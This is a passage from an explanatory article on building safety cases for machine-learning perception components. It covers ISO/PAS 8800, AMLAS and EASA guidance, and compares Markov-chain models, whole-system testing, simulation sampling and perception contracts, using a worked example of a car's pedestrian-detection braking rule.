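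That judgement concerns the vehicle's behaviour, so a recall figure cannot settle it. Separate confusion matrices for each condition, combined with a system model, can support the argument about known scenarios. They provide no evidence about scenarios missing from the test set, so developers need other evidence for those, such as long drives in varied surroundings.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles. Developers following it derive the component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, justify their data, test the component and present an assurance argument. The document sets no universal pass mark for recall or any other metric, so developers have to justify their own.

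Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (2021), a method for building the machine-learning part of a safety case. Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson, two of the developers of FACT, co-wrote it. The method has six stages, from defining the component's role in the system to testing the component after integration. Each stage has a template for the argument and a list of the evidence that argument needs. Developers also turn the system's safety requirements into performance and robustness requirements for the component. The five claims about a confusion matrix would fit into several of the stages.

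In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. Under the paper, applicants define the operating conditions, choose performance metrics, relate the component to a safety assessment of the system, and provide evidence that the component's performance will carry over to new data. In November 2025, the agency requested comments on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). Pai found that the European guidance lacked a derivation of error rates. A system model can supply one, but none of these documents prescribes the Markov-chain method.

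### Compared with testing alone and worst-case bounds

Testing only the whole system avoids most of the assumptions. Nobody has to choose labels or decide whether misses are independent, because each run includes whatever the classifier and the car do. The test conditions still have to match those in operation. For a permitted failure rate of 1 in 100, about 300 independent runs without a failure are enough, so building a Markov chain may not be worth the trouble.

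The chain becomes more useful as the limit gets stricter or the design changes. If engineers change the braking rule, they can recompute the failure probability from the same confusion matrix in seconds, as long as the new rule does not take the car into situations the matrix does not cover. With a whole-system test, they would have to start again. The chain also shows which error contributes most to the failures, which 1,000 runs with three failures may not show.

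A third possibility is to sample simulated runs of the model instead of solving it exactly. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* notes that this takes less computation but gives a different kind of guarantee, since the result has its own sampling error. Sampling is also unsuitable when the model leaves some choices open, such as the order of light and dark stretches, because each simulation has to use a particular order, whereas a model checker can search for the worst one.

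Worst-case methods replace error rates with a perception contract, which is a limit that the perception system's error must never exceed. An analyst might prove, for example, that an aircraft stays on the taxiway as long as its position estimate is within 1 metre of the truth. The proof holds however the errors depend on each other, and it needs no estimate of how common each condition is. But neural networks occasionally make very large errors, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* points out that contracts do not quantify safety when the perception system breaks them.

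The two approaches can work together. The four-look car always stops if the classifier misses the pedestrian at most once during the approach, since any three detections out of four include two in a row. This condition can serve as a simple contract for the classifier. With independent misses at a rate of 10%, the classifier violates the contract in 5.2% of approaches, so the car fails to stop in at most 5.2%. The exact failure rate is 2.8%, because the car still stops in some approaches with two misses.

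Testers can measure, without assuming independence, how often the classifier breaks the contract if they count the approaches with two or more misses. If 5% of pedestrians are undetectable, this happens in about 6.5% of approaches, which is still above the car's true failure rate of 5.8%. The method gives a more cautious figure and requires recordings of whole approaches, so a confusion matrix built from separate images is not enough.
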